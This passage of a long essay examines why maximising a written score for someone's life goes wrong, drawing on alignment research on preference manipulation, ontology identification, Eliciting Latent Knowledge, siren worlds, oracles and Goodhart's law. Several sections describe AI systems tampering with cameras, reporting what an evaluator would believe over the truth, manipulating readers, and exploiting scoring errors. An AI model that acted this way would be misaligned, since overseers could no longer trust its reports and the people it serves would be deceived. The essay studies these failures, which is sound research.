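Derek's change of heart is a side effect of the plan, but in other cases a plan scores so well because it changes the person. Carroll and colleagues model a person as having several possible states of mind. She scores the machine's actions differently in each state, and those actions can move her from one state to another.

In the simplest example, the machine can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob at first rates the conspiracy theories at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates them at +100. If doing nothing counts as 0 and each step is scored by Bob's opinion at that step, showing him conspiracy theories totals −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. Over any period longer than two steps, the highest-scoring policy is to convert him and keep showing him conspiracy theories. Bob's later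 approval is real, so the machine has no error to correct.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which of a person's judgements should count. Every rule either rewarded some influence that the person might reject or was so cautious that the machine could often do nothing useful.

| Rule | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Her view at each moment, for that moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
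| Final | Her view at the end, for the whole period | Allows any influence that she ends up approving of |
| Initial | Her view at the start, for the whole period | Can lock in early opinions or make her later self miserable |
| Natural shifts | The views she would have come to without the machine | Gives up on helping her to improve on those views |
| Constrained real-time | As real-time, but the machine may not alter how her views develop | Often permits only inaction |
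| Myopic | Her view now, looking one step ahead | Still rewards clickbait, and plans badly |
| Privileged | One version of her that somebody selects as correct | Somebody has to make the selection |
| Unanimous | Every version of her that the machine could bring about | Often permits only inaction |

Anyone who writes S has to pick one of these rules, whether or not she notices. If she fixes the weights today and applies them to her whole life, she has chosen something close to the initial rule. If S is the sum of her future answers to the life-satisfaction ladder, she has chosen the real-time rule. If S depends only on her deathbed verdict, she has chosen the final rule, under which Bob's conversion is worthwhile after a single step.

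Limiting the box to printing a list doesn't help much, because the steps on the list can send her to a persuasive preacher or away from friends who would have disagreed with her. A shorter planning period removes some opportunities for influence but leaves out harms that appear later. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, clickbait pleases the user at once but leaves her disillusioned afterwards, so a machine that plans one step ahead chooses it and one that plans further ahead doesn't.

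A ban on all influence would rule out teachers and therapists, whom people consult partly to change, so the drafter would have to say which kinds of influence are legitimate. *Constructive Alignment* points out that a score for satisfied preferences can't make this distinction, because it treats a system that respects people's agency the same as one that gets their agreement by shaping what they want.

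### Can a score reward running one's own life?

Many people want to make their own decisions as well as have good things happen to them. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill wrote that a person who lets the world choose his plan of life needs no faculty except ape-like imitation. Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), described the autonomous person as part author of his own life and set three conditions for autonomy: the mental abilities to form and carry out plans, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Someone who follows a list of steps from the box may meet the first condition but have trouble with the others, because the list gives her one option at a time and she can't tell whether it contains manipulation.

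A defender of the wish can reply that the wisher is still autonomous, because she chose to ask and can stop following the list whenever she likes. People hand over decisions to doctors and running coaches without losing their autonomy. This reply is convincing for a training schedule, but less so for a fifty-year plan that includes whom to marry, particularly if the box has predicted when she might rebel and arranged earlier steps to prevent it.

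Suppose she adds self-direction to S as another attribute. She then has to define it, and a thought experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky shows why this is hard. A powerful AI predicts that you will earn $999,750 on your own, and gives you $250 to make sure you have at least $1,000,000. If it would have topped up any shortfall, your work made no difference to whether you reached the million, even though you earned nearly all of it. Now suppose the AI instead gives you $1,000,000 unconditionally and you earn the same $999,750 on top. It has given you far more help, yet every dollar you earned added a dollar to the total. Yudkowsky concluded that a wish not to be optimised too hard by someone else depends on how the helper reaches its decisions as well as on the outcome.

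One reader of his essay proposed a clearer test, which is to ask what the AI would have done if the person had worked more or less. In principle, a program could apply this test by checking how much a plan's results depend on her choices. A fixed list of steps would do badly because it leaves her nothing to decide. A plan would have to leave some choices to her, such as "take whichever job you prefer", and its results would have to depend on what she chose.

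Blindly maximising how much her choices matter also goes wrong, because the easiest way to do it is to make them dangerous, so that every choice leads to either a fortune or ruin. S would also have to specify how much should depend on her and which kinds of decision are worth having. Yudkowsky suggested helping people through stable, understandable rules that they can use for their own purposes. Under such rules, a person might ask for a cure for her migraines and plan the rest of her life herself.

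### Is an incomplete ranking good enough?

Someone could accept these difficulties and still think the wish is worth making. She may have no ranking between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, but she can rank both above forty years in a cell. The wording of a question may change her preference between two nearly equal bets, but it would hardly change her preference between a life full of friends and a life full of pain. If every reasonable way of filling the gaps in her ranking puts a life near the bottom, the gaps don't matter for that life. An imperfect score might therefore be enough to keep her away from terrible lives, which is a large part of what she wants.

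The unanimous rule in the table formalises a similar idea. Carroll and colleagues call a policy unambiguously desirable if every version of the person that the machine could bring about rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, they select one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another. But in the conspiracy example, only inaction passes, because the original Bob rates showing him the theories below doing nothing.

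A more powerful machine also makes unanimity harder to reach, because it could turn her into more kinds of person. Some of these might approve of lives she now considers terrible, and could veto her rescue from them. To exclude these versions from the vote, she must decide which changes of mind are legitimate, and preferences alone don't settle that. The reply therefore works best for harms that almost any version of her would recognise, such as constant pain. It gives her a reason to reject certain plans, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining plans the box should choose.

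Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that even a complete and stable set of preferences would be the wrong thing to maximise, because preferences derive from values such as honesty and friendship, and utility theory gives no guidance on which preferences are worth having. They accept single-number scores for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to weigh cost against quality. For broader help, they propose the standard of a good assistant, who doesn't presume to know which option is best when a choice is hard, and who helps the person make an informed decision without trying to optimise her life.

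The proposal by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues fits the difficulties in this section better than a lifetime score does, but it leaves open who decides what good assistance is. They think society will have to decide that collectively. The proposal also doesn't give the person with the box a program to submit. A good assistant can ask her again next year what she wants, but the box answers only one question, using what she wrote down beforehand.

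## How would the machine know who the person is and what they can do?

What the person writes down beforehand must refer to her, her surroundings and what she can do. How much of this she must supply depends on the machine. The box in *Asking Precise Questions* is program-only, so it has only the scoring program to work with. The more capable box that the proposer needed has a world model and has learned from data how the world works, so it may already contain a detailed description of her.

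### The program-only box

For a program-only box, the score for a life has to take this form:

S(x) = Q(W(p, x))

Here x is the list of steps, p describes the person and her surroundings today, W is a program that calculates what happens, and Q is the quality-of-life measure.

Nobody can write W or p in full. One participant in the thread doubted that people could yet describe the physical systems in synthetic biology or nanotechnology well enough to state the main problems precisely, and a woman with a job and a family is harder to describe than either. She could write a cruder W, such as a spreadsheet of the average effects of income, exercise and friendship on health. The box would then find the life that scores highest in the spreadsheet. If each friend adds a tenth of a year of life and the spreadsheet has no limit, ten thousand friends add a thousand years. A very detailed W raises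 a moral problem, because a simulation accurate enough to show how she would feel might itself have feelings. Scoring a miserable plan would then mean making someone live through it.

With several questions, she could get W from the box. The post allows requests such as "write me a short program which predicts this data". She could hand over years of diaries, medical records and video, ask for a short program that predicts them, and use that program in her next request. The program has to be short because a long one could just store the records and print them out. A program that predicted her diary well would probably contain a lot of information about her, but none of that information would be labelled.

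One participant expected something like the box with a world model to arrive first, as a powerful forecaster that predicts the next symbol in a stream. Its owner needs a way to tell the forecaster which part of its model S is about, but she doesn't need a simulation of her own.

### Finding diamonds in a model

In AI alignment, an ontology is the set of things that a model treats the world as made of. *Ontology identification* shows how hard it is to identify a particular thing in a learned ontology, even when the goal is much simpler than a good life. In its example, the machine has to make as much diamond as possible, and the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

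Suppose the machine is AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power, and its designer wants it to make diamonds. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions affect its sensor readings and rewards, and relies on those that predict well. Each hypothesis is a program. The designer can interpret the program's output, because it has to match the signal from a webcam, but she has no general rule for finding what represents diamonds in the program's internal workings. If she rewards the machine when the webcam shows diamonds, it can put pictures of diamonds in front of the webcam instead of making any.

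She could instead allow only hypotheses about atoms. Carbon atoms get the code 6, and the score counts every 6 attached to exactly four other 6s. This fails once the machine receives evidence of nuclear and quantum physics, because none of its hypotheses contains protons or quantum fields. The simplest explanation left is a giant computer, made of old-fashioned atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. The machine would try to make diamond in the universe around that computer, and it is hard to guess what it would do in ours.

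The common-sense response is to decide that carbon atoms were nuclei with six protons all along, and carry on. *Ontology identification* calls this step utility rebinding and says that finding a formula for it is an open problem. Even after this step, the original goal doesn't specify whether to count carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) attempts a general method. In its example, a machine models a corridor as four cells and has the goal of standing at the right-hand end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program searches for maps from the new cells to the old ones and back that let each model simulate the other as accurately as possible. Each new cell then gets the score of the old cell it maps to, or an average if it maps to several. The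 best result from ten runs matched the new ends with the old ends and split the new middle cell almost evenly between the two old middle cells. The right-hand end kept its score of 1 and every other cell got 0, as most people would want.

This machine can detect when it has reached either end of the corridor, which helped. If the goal had been to stand in the second cell from the left, the same map would have given the new second cell a score of 1 and the middle cell 0.503. Nothing about the corridor shows whether the middle cell should get about half the full score. De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models.

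A wisher could meet this problem even if the machine discovers no new physics. *Ontology identification* predicts that it will arise whenever a machine finds a more efficient way to represent what it already knows. If S refers to "my friends" as the machine represented them in January, and by June its model describes her social life in terms of messages, favours and stress hormones, "my friends" has to be translated into those terms before S can score anything.

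### Wanting things that may not exist

Any good model of the world includes diamonds, but people also care about things that may exist only in their own model of it. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* describes people's values as a function of latent variables, which are quantities that people infer because they can't observe them directly. Trees, atoms and other people's moods are all latent variables, since the eye receives only light.

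Most people want these things to be true, not just to believe them. Someone who wants her friends to be happy isn't satisfied if they only look happy to her. Wentworth asked what a machine should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. If it uses her model of the world, it will plan around ghosts and make bad predictions. If it uses a better model, there are no ghosts in it for the score to refer to. The same can happen with a more ordinary wish, such as a woman's wish to marry her soulmate, when the machine's model contains only a large number of men she would get on with more or less well.

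She could try ranking pictures of possible outcomes, so that the machine learns what she wants without her having to define it. Wentworth objects that people rank outcomes by what they notice. They would mark down a world where the news shows mass graves, but might miss a genocide that no picture showed, so the machine could learn that they prefer genocides to go unreported. Someone who ranked pictures of possible marriages would have the same problem with a well-hidden affair.

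One reader of the post replied that nobody should impose a general rule for matching one model to another. People often discover that something they valued doesn't exist, and they have views about how to respond, so a machine could try to learn which responses they would endorse. This seems right for the ghosts, since someone who stops believing in them may still want to honour the dead, and may be content if the plan includes visits to her grandmother's grave. But it leaves more to write, because a score for a single question must then include how she would revise her ideas after discoveries she hasn't made yet.

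### Fooling the cameras

Even if the machine's model contains the thing she cares about, computing S still requires reading that thing's value, and the easiest way is to use sensors. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), examines a machine that predicts what cameras will show and a planner that picks actions whose predicted pictures look good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The machine's model may represent the tampering, since it needs to predict the pictures, but the pictures the planner scores don't show it.

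For the wish, the sensor might be the phone on which she reports how she feels several times a day. A plan that has somebody else enter the reports would get a perfect score however she felt.

An obvious remedy is to train the machine to answer questions about what is really happening, but the trainers can mark only the answers they can check. In those cases, a machine that reports what its model contains gives the same answers as one that reports what a person watching the cameras would conclude, so training rewards both equally. Their answers differ only when someone has fooled the cameras. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an announcement inviting solutions, ARC said it could describe a failure for every training strategy it had thought of so far.

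Friedl, Ward and colleagues have since proved a version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). They define an evaluation simulator as a system that gives whatever answer its evaluator would believe. If the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every system capable enough to give the highest-scoring answers in all conditions is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator. In one of their examples, a system learns to spot faulty code from an engineer's labels, which are all correct. Saying whether the code works and saying what the engineer would think both get full marks in training, and the answers differ only on bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

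This result covers only training that depends on a system's behaviour, so it does not rule out methods that examine the system's workings. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the machine and the people questioning it use the same list of variables, which sets aside the difficulty with diamonds and ghosts. They ask what an honest answer could mean when a question is about something with no counterpart in the machine's model.

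### Looking inside the model

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) proposed one way to use a system's workings. ARC would take many cases where a diamond really did stay in its vault and find the explanation, inside the model, for why it predicts pictures of a diamond. ARC would then check whether the same explanation applies in a new case. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same because the fake is a good copy. The usual explanation, that light is bouncing off the same stable arrangement of atoms, no longer holds. ARC admitted that it didn't yet have an adequate definition of an explanation and that finding explanations for a real model might prove impossible.

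Experiments in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) offer some encouragement. The researchers trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple formulas applied to the models' internal activity could usually recover the right answer even when the output was wrong. The researchers could check this because they had created the errors, but nobody has an answer key for whether a plan would make someone's life go well.

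Other work asks whether learned models have separate parts that a score could refer to. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) starts from the problem that several sets of hidden variables can fit the same observations equally well, so observations alone can't show which set is the true one. *DSReg* (2026) considers a model that has captured everything relevant but mixed the factors together. Suppose two factors in her life are health, h, and friendship, f, and the model stores h + f and h − f. The model has lost no information, but a score based only on h + f could be the same for a healthy person with no friends and a sick person with many. *DSReg* offers a method that, under certain assumptions, separates the factors, though it leaves their order and sign unknown. Somebody must still find out which variable is friendship and whether a higher value means more or less of it,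 because a box that maximised it with the sign reversed would leave her without friends.

The most direct recent answer to the pointers problem is from Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, who asked when one party can be certain that a concept has a counterpart in another's model. Suppose she and the machine make the same predictions about two separate parts of a tank of gas, but may explain them with different unseen quantities. Her concept of temperature meets two conditions:

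- Given the temperature, the details of one part provide no further information about the other.
- She can work out the temperature from either part alone.

Temperature is therefore information that both parts carry. The machine's unseen quantities have to account for everything the two parts share, so they must determine the temperature, whatever else they contain. If she could not work out her concept from one of the parts, the machine might use that part's details as its own explanation, and the translation would fail. Wentworth and Lorell proved that, in this setting, only concepts that meet both conditions have the guarantee.

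The result also holds approximately. If someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then 1,000 times more, the second batch nearly always makes clear whether heads came up more often in the first. The average uncertainty is 0.058 bits (a fair coin toss has 1 bit). Anyone who knows the bias can then tell which side came up more often in the first batch with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

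Some things a person values probably meet the two conditions fairly well. A person's daughter is recognisable from either her face or her voice, so a machine that explains how the two go together should have something in its model that corresponds to the daughter. If a friend's hidden resentment shows in neither his conversation nor his letters, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the model has anything corresponding to it. The theorem also requires the machine and the person to make the same predictions about the two parts, which is less likely when the machine understands those parts much better than the person does.

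### Who counts as "me"?

S also has to pick out one particular person. "Whoever submitted this request" may be enough on the first day, and a proposal called QACI would locate someone by a unique piece of data. But S has to keep referring to the same person for the next fifty years, and she may change in ways that make it unclear who that is.

Derek Parfit imagined a machine that scans a traveller, destroys her body and builds an exact replica on Mars. In a second version, the scanner leaves the original alive, so two people remember stepping into it. He thought that in some cases of this kind there is no further fact about which person is really her, but a scoring program still has to return a number in those cases.

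| Rule for "me" | After copying | After a brain alteration | After a change of character |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same living body | Counts the original only | Counts her even if little of her mind is left | Counts her |
| Anyone who remembers making the wish | Counts every copy | Stops counting her if the memory goes | Counts her |
| Anyone with her present character and aims | Counts each copy until it changes | Depends on what the alteration affects | Stops counting her |

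A search can exploit each rule. If S adds up good years over everyone who remembers making the wish, a thousand copies that live for one year each score higher than one life of eighty years. If some years would have negative scores, a plan can raise the total by giving her amnesia first, because the person who lives through them no longer counts towards S. Under the rule based on character, the plan would change her character before the bad years began. The rule based on the body prevents the plan from gaining by copying her or by altering her mind to exclude bad years, but it would count a contented patient with no memory of her former life as a complete success.

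*Ontology identification* points out that someone who redefines "person" in terms of parts of the brain and mental abilities has implicitly decided whether chimpanzees are persons, perhaps without thinking about chimpanzees. A drafter who defines "me" by memory may likewise have decided that she won't matter once she has advanced dementia.

She can avoid some of these puzzles by excluding candidate plans that involve copying or drastic brain alteration. Copying is easy enough to exclude, but the limit on brain alteration is harder to draw, since antidepressants, alcohol and learning Spanish all alter the brain.

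### How many plans are there?

The candidate set must be defined separately. Suppose she makes 20 decisions a day, with 10 options for each. Over 50 years she makes 20 × 365 × 50 = 365,000 decisions, so there are about 10³⁶⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Picking the best one takes about 1.2 million bits of optimisation, compared with about 18,000 if she made one yes-or-no choice a day.

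The size of the set matters because decisions interact. Learning Portuguese adds more to S if she later moves to Lisbon, and the move depends on a job she may not have applied for. If each decision added a fixed amount to S regardless of the others, the box could choose the best of ten options separately for each of the 365,000 decisions, checking only 3.65 million options in total.

These figures are for fixed plans, where she takes the same steps whatever happens. A fixed plan to catch the 8.10 train doesn't cover what to do if the train isn't running. A conditional plan includes an instruction for each way events might have gone so far, so there are many more possible plans. Suppose each decision is followed by an event with only two possible outcomes. The twentieth decision of the day then needs 2¹⁹ = 524,288 instructions, one for each possible history, and the whole day needs 1,048,575.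 With ten options for each instruction, there are 10 to the power of 1,048,575 conditional plans for a single day, far more than the number of fixed plans for fifty years.

Nobody could read a conditional plan written out in full, so the box would have to give her a few general rules, or a program to consult as she goes. The program can respond to a cancelled train, but she would find it harder to inspect than a list.

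She must also decide what counts as an option. If she writes the options herself, the best one may not be among them. If she allows anything her body can do, the options include every thousand-character text she could already type if somebody told her which keys to press. One of those texts might be the recipe for a new medicine, and another might be an email that gets an innocent rival arrested.

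### Steps she could take but wouldn't

Most people are physically able to get up at five every morning for fifty years, but few would. In 1986 the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed a case that shows why the difference between "could" and "would" matters. Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. He could do both, but if he accepted he would never get round to writing, and that would be worse than letting somebody else review the book. Philosophers disagree about whether he ought to accept.

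Writing the review might score 10, declining 6, and accepting but not writing it 0. With these scores, a box that assumes he will follow each plan exactly will recommend that he accept and write the review. If the box instead accounts for the chance that he won't write it, it will recommend accepting only if he is more than 60% likely to write it.

It is unrealistic to assume that she will follow a long plan perfectly. If she has a 99.99% chance of following each of the 365,000 steps, independently of the others, her chance of following all of them is 0.9999^365,000, or less than one in a million billion. The best plan for someone who never slips may be terrible for someone who does, just as a quick route up a cliff may be safe only for a climber who never misses a hold.

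So it seems better to score each plan by what would happen if the box handed it to her. Each candidate is then a text, and its score is the quality of the life she would lead after reading it.

### The plan as a message

This change makes the score more realistic, but it also rewards persuasion. A text can now score well because its advice is good or because of how reading it affects her. Some of these effects may be welcome, such as an argument that gets her to see a doctor. But the search will also select threats, flattery and false promises wherever they raise S. If S depends on how satisfied she says she is, the highest-scoring text might change her answers without changing the rest of her life.

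A participant in the thread raised a similar worry about machine translation, that a clever enough system might hide something in text that many people would read. Another replied that a machine able to do that should also understand vague requests, so nobody would need to ask it precise questions. That reply doesn't hold for a blind search, because if W contains an accurate simulation of how she reacts to what she reads, the box can try one text after another and keep whichever scores best, without understanding persuasion. The original worry was weaker for translation, though, because a formula such as METEOR compares texts with reference translations and doesn't measure their effect on readers.

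She can remove this incentive by going back to scoring plans as if she will follow them exactly, since persuasive wording would then not raise the score. But the box would then be planning for somebody who never departs from a plan. Unless she can specify which kinds of influence are acceptable, she has to accept either unrealistic plans or a score that rewards influence over her.

### Plans that look good on inspection

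Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, described what can happen when the search rewards a person's approval. He imagined a malicious AI whose only freedom is to choose which possible future worlds to show people. It designs what he called a siren world, which seems irresistibly attractive but hides enormous suffering in details that nobody will check. Siren worlds are possible whether or not an AI designs them, so a search through all possible worlds for the one people like best may find a siren world even without malice.

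There may be more really good worlds than siren worlds, because hiding misery takes effort, but Armstrong argued that the highest-scoring world could still be what he called a marketing world, where everything serves to impress the inspector. If one ruler has a population of independent, happy people and another has puppets that can display any emotion on command, the puppets will probably do better on whatever test of happiness an observer chooses. A follow-up post, also called *The Pointers Problem*, adds that a machine would have this problem even if it judged the options with a perfect model of a person, because its search would favour what looks good to her.

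How well she can protect herself by reading the plan before she acts on it depends on whether S includes her approval. If S has nothing to do with her approval, her reading is a separate check, because the search hasn't selected plans for passing it. If S includes a prediction of whether she will approve, the search has already selected plans that pass this check. Asking again after each rejection is an intermediate case, because her rejections also select for plans she will approve. Choosing the plan she likes best out of ten adds only about 3.3 bits of selection for her approval, compared with 1.2 million bits of selection in the full search.

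Armstrong suggested searching fewer worlds. Suppose one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is a siren world. A random sample of 10¹¹⁰ worlds would contain about ten billion acceptable ones and almost certainly no siren worlds. Nobody knows the real proportions, so nobody can be sure what sample size is right. His more practical version was to have the search choose answers to 25 important yes-or-no questions, which gives 2²⁵, or about 33 million, possible futures. Because people choose the questions, these futures are more likely to include a good one than a random sample of the same size. For the wisher, the questions might be whether to change career, have a child or move nearer her sister. None of the options may start another optimiser with the same goal, which rules out "do whatever this program tells you".

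Armstrong also worked on oracles, machines that only answer questions. With Xavier O'Rorke, he proposed two restrictions meant to stop an oracle from gaining anything by manipulating its readers. One limits how much it can transmit, for instance by making it choose from a short list of answers that people have written. If she writes 1,000 plans and the oracle picks one, it sends her less than 10 bits of information, and she reads only words she wrote herself.

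Their other design is the counterfactual oracle. Occasionally, at random, a device erases the oracle's answer before anyone sees it. The oracle earns a score only on those occasions, when its owners compare the erased answer with what happened. Since nobody has read the answers that are scored, the oracle can't raise its score by influencing readers. This suits predictions, such as what her blood pressure will be in five years if she never sees the forecast. A life plan can't be scored this way, because a plan that nobody reads has no effect on anyone's life. She could ask the oracle how she would feel after ten years in each of two careers only if she could end up in one of them without reading its answer.

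## Why does a sensible measure fail when it is maximised?

Suppose the box has a good world model, knows who she is, and can predict which steps she would really take. Maximising her score can still give her a bad life, even if the score agrees well with her own judgement about every life she has come across. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when somebody relies on them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Both versions are now called Goodhart's law.

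Neither version explains how a measure fails, or whether the result is a small loss or a disaster. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the failures into four kinds. Regressional failures occur when an option is chosen partly because error raised its score. Extremal failures occur when the search goes beyond the conditions in which people observed the link between score and value. Causal failures occur when somebody changes the score, or something connected with it, in a way that breaks the link. Adversarial failures occur when other people exploit the score for their own aims. One bad plan may involve several of these failures, but they need different remedies.

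### Selecting for error

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described the regressional kind before it had that name. Suppose three projects are all worth exactly zero, and an analyst estimates the value of each with a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. If a manager picks the project with the highest estimate, that estimate will average 0.85. None of the estimates is biased, but picking the highest leads the manager to expect a gain from a project that is worth nothing.

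The same thing happens with life plans. Let

S = V + error

where V and the error are independent, and both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. S then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of a million draws from a standard bell curve averages about 4.86, so the winning plan scores about 1.41 × 4.86 = 6.9. Since V and the error vary equally, each contributes half of that on average. The box promises her 6.9 and she gets about 3.4. Had the box been able to rank plans by V, she would have got 4.9.

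This is a fairly mild curse. A plan picked at random would have been worth 0, so the search has helped her a lot, and searching harder would help her more.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust the estimates by Bayesian methods, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". In this example, that means halving every score. Halving cures the disappointment, but it doesn't change which plan wins. The adjustment affects her choice only if some scores are more reliable than others. The best estimate of a plan's true value is then

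S × variance of V ÷ (variance of V + variance of that plan's error)

Suppose a plan to move nearer her sister scores 3, with an error variance of 0.25. A plan to join a commune on a floating platform scores 5, with an error variance of 4. Dividing each score by 1 plus its error variance gives 3 ÷ 1.25 = 2.4 and 5 ÷ 5 = 1, so she should move nearer her sister. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they act in, calls the regressional kind of failure the easiest to beat for this reason. But the adjustment requires her to know how unreliable each score is, which is hard for plans nobody has tried.

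### Errors with heavy tails

Very large errors are extremely rare under a bell curve. They are more likely when the error has a heavy tail, which means that the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. For example, suppose the chance that the error exceeds x is 1/x³, for every x above 1. One plan in a thousand then has an error above 10, and one in a million has an error above 100. The table gives the average true value of the winning plan with this error and with the bell-curve error, when V follows the same bell curve as before.

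| Plans compared | Bell-curve error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.04 |

With ten plans, the score is a good guide in both cases. Among a million plans, at least one usually has an error of around 100 or more, while hardly any have a true value above 5. The winner is therefore the plan that the score overrates most, and its true value is close to that of a plan picked at random. The extra searching leaves her worse off than if she had compared only ten plans.

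Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version. They considered all the candidates that score at least t and let t grow. The average true value of those candidates returns to the average for the whole set if four conditions hold:

- V and the error are independent.
- V has a finite average.
- The error is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than having a heavy tail. It means that when the sum of two errors is very large, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it.
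- V's tail is sufficiently lighter than the error's. For some p above 1, tᵖ times the chance that V exceeds t becomes negligible compared with the chance that the error does.

More reassuringly, they also proved that the expected true value grows without limit as t rises if three conditions hold: V has no upper limit, the error is independent of V, and the error's tail falls faster than any exponential, as a bell curve's does.

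Independence matters a great deal here, as one of their examples shows. Suppose the score is exactly right for every plan whose true value lies outside the range from −1 to 1, but has a bell-curve error with a standard deviation of 2 for ordinary plans inside that range. The error is zero on average for every value of V, and it has a light tail. A plan can score 10 by really being worth 10, which happens about once in 10²³ plans, or by being an ordinary plan with an error of 9 or more, which is vastly more common. Nearly all the top scorers are therefore ordinary plans, and however hard the box searches, their average true value never gets above 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it is 1, because the search still prefers the better of the ordinary plans.)

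Some errors in a quality-of-life score are limited in size, such as the points a respondent takes off because she is in a bad mood. Errors in a formula may grow without limit. The spreadsheet that predicts a longer life with every extra friend is slightly wrong for someone with twelve friends, but absurdly wrong for someone with ten thousand.

A high correlation between score and value gives less protection than one might expect. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with errors whose tail follows a power law, like the 1/x³ above. As selection becomes stricter, the average true value first rises and then falls back to where it started. For a correlation of ρ between score and value, they suggest that it can be counterproductive to select a smaller fraction than

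√(1/ρ² − 1)

This is roughly the top half of the candidates if ρ is 0.9, and the top 14% if ρ is 0.99. She would need a correlation of 0.99995 to select the top 1% safely. These figures are a rule of thumb. In another of their examples, where the true value also has a power-law tail, the harm begins only after about 22 bits of selection, or one candidate in four million, which the box's search would far exceed.

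### Goods the score leaves out

A score can contain no random error and still fail because it omits something. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about L attributes of the world but gives a machine a score that covers only J of them (J < L). She always prefers more of each attribute, but they all draw on shared, limited resources, and each has a lowest possible level.

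For a small case, suppose she has 16 waking hours a day and divides them between her health, h, and her friends, f. The true value of her day is

V = √h + √f

Because of the square roots, each extra hour on one thing adds less than the hour before, so an even split is best and gives √8 + √8 = 5.66. If S is √h alone, the box gives all 16 hours to health and none to her friends, for a true value of √16 = 4.00.

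She may not notice the problem at first. Suppose she starts with 2 hours on health and 14 with friends, for a true value of 5.16. As the box moves hours from friends to health, both S and V rise until the split is even. After that, S keeps rising while V falls. Beyond 14 hours of health, she is worse off than when she began.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in their first theorem that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute that the score omits has fallen to its lowest level. Otherwise, the machine could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the score, and get a higher score.

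With square roots, having no time for friends lowers V by only a limited amount. Now suppose V = ln h + ln f, where ln is the natural logarithm. An even split gives V = 4.16. Leaving one minute a day for friends gives −1.32, and one second gives −5.42. As the time for friends approaches zero, V falls without limit, although S never gets above ln 16 = 2.77.

Their second theorem identifies when the loss can be arbitrarily large. For any level of true value, however low, fully optimising the incomplete score will leave the person at or below that level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete score that always rewards more of the attributes it covers, provided that the set of achievable states at or above any given level of value is compact (closed and bounded). Roughly, compactness here means that changing the world too far in any direction is either impossible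 or undesirable. Diminishing returns tend to produce this condition, because the machine has to give up more and more of what the person lacks to gain something she already has plenty of.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrated the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. An even allocation gives 5 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 20. If the system maximises only revenue and engagement quality and lets the other two fall to zero, the true value is about 7.1 + 7.1 = 14.1. The true value eventually fell whichever two attributes the score covered.

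The theorems assume that the attributes compete for resources such as hours, money or attention. If an omitted good uses none of these, raising the score does not require reducing it, though nothing protects it either. The loss also disappears if the machine leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, or if the wisher can revise the score along the way. But she may not know what she has omitted, and she gets only one question, so she cannot revise the score later.

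Getting a weight wrong usually costs much less than leaving something out, as the square-root example shows.

| What the box maximises | Hours on health | Hours with friends | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| √h + √f (the true value) | 8 | 8 | 5.66 |
| √h + 2√f (friendship counts double) | 3.2 | 12.8 | 5.37 |
| √h (friendship omitted) | 16 | 0 | 4.00 |
| h + 0.99f (both included, no diminishing returns) | 16 | 0 | 4.00 |

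The last row shows that including every good in the score isn't enough. The score h + 0.99f includes friendship at almost exactly the right exchange rate for someone near an even split. But the rate never changes, so the box trades away every hour with friends for a slightly higher score. Any score that adds up attributes using fixed weights has this weakness unless the attributes are measured on scales that allow for diminishing returns.

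### Lives unlike any in the data

The fixed exchange rate is an example of what Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency, one of two forms of extremal failure. A simple formula fits the cases people have seen, but optimisation then moves to cases where the terms the formula left out matter most.

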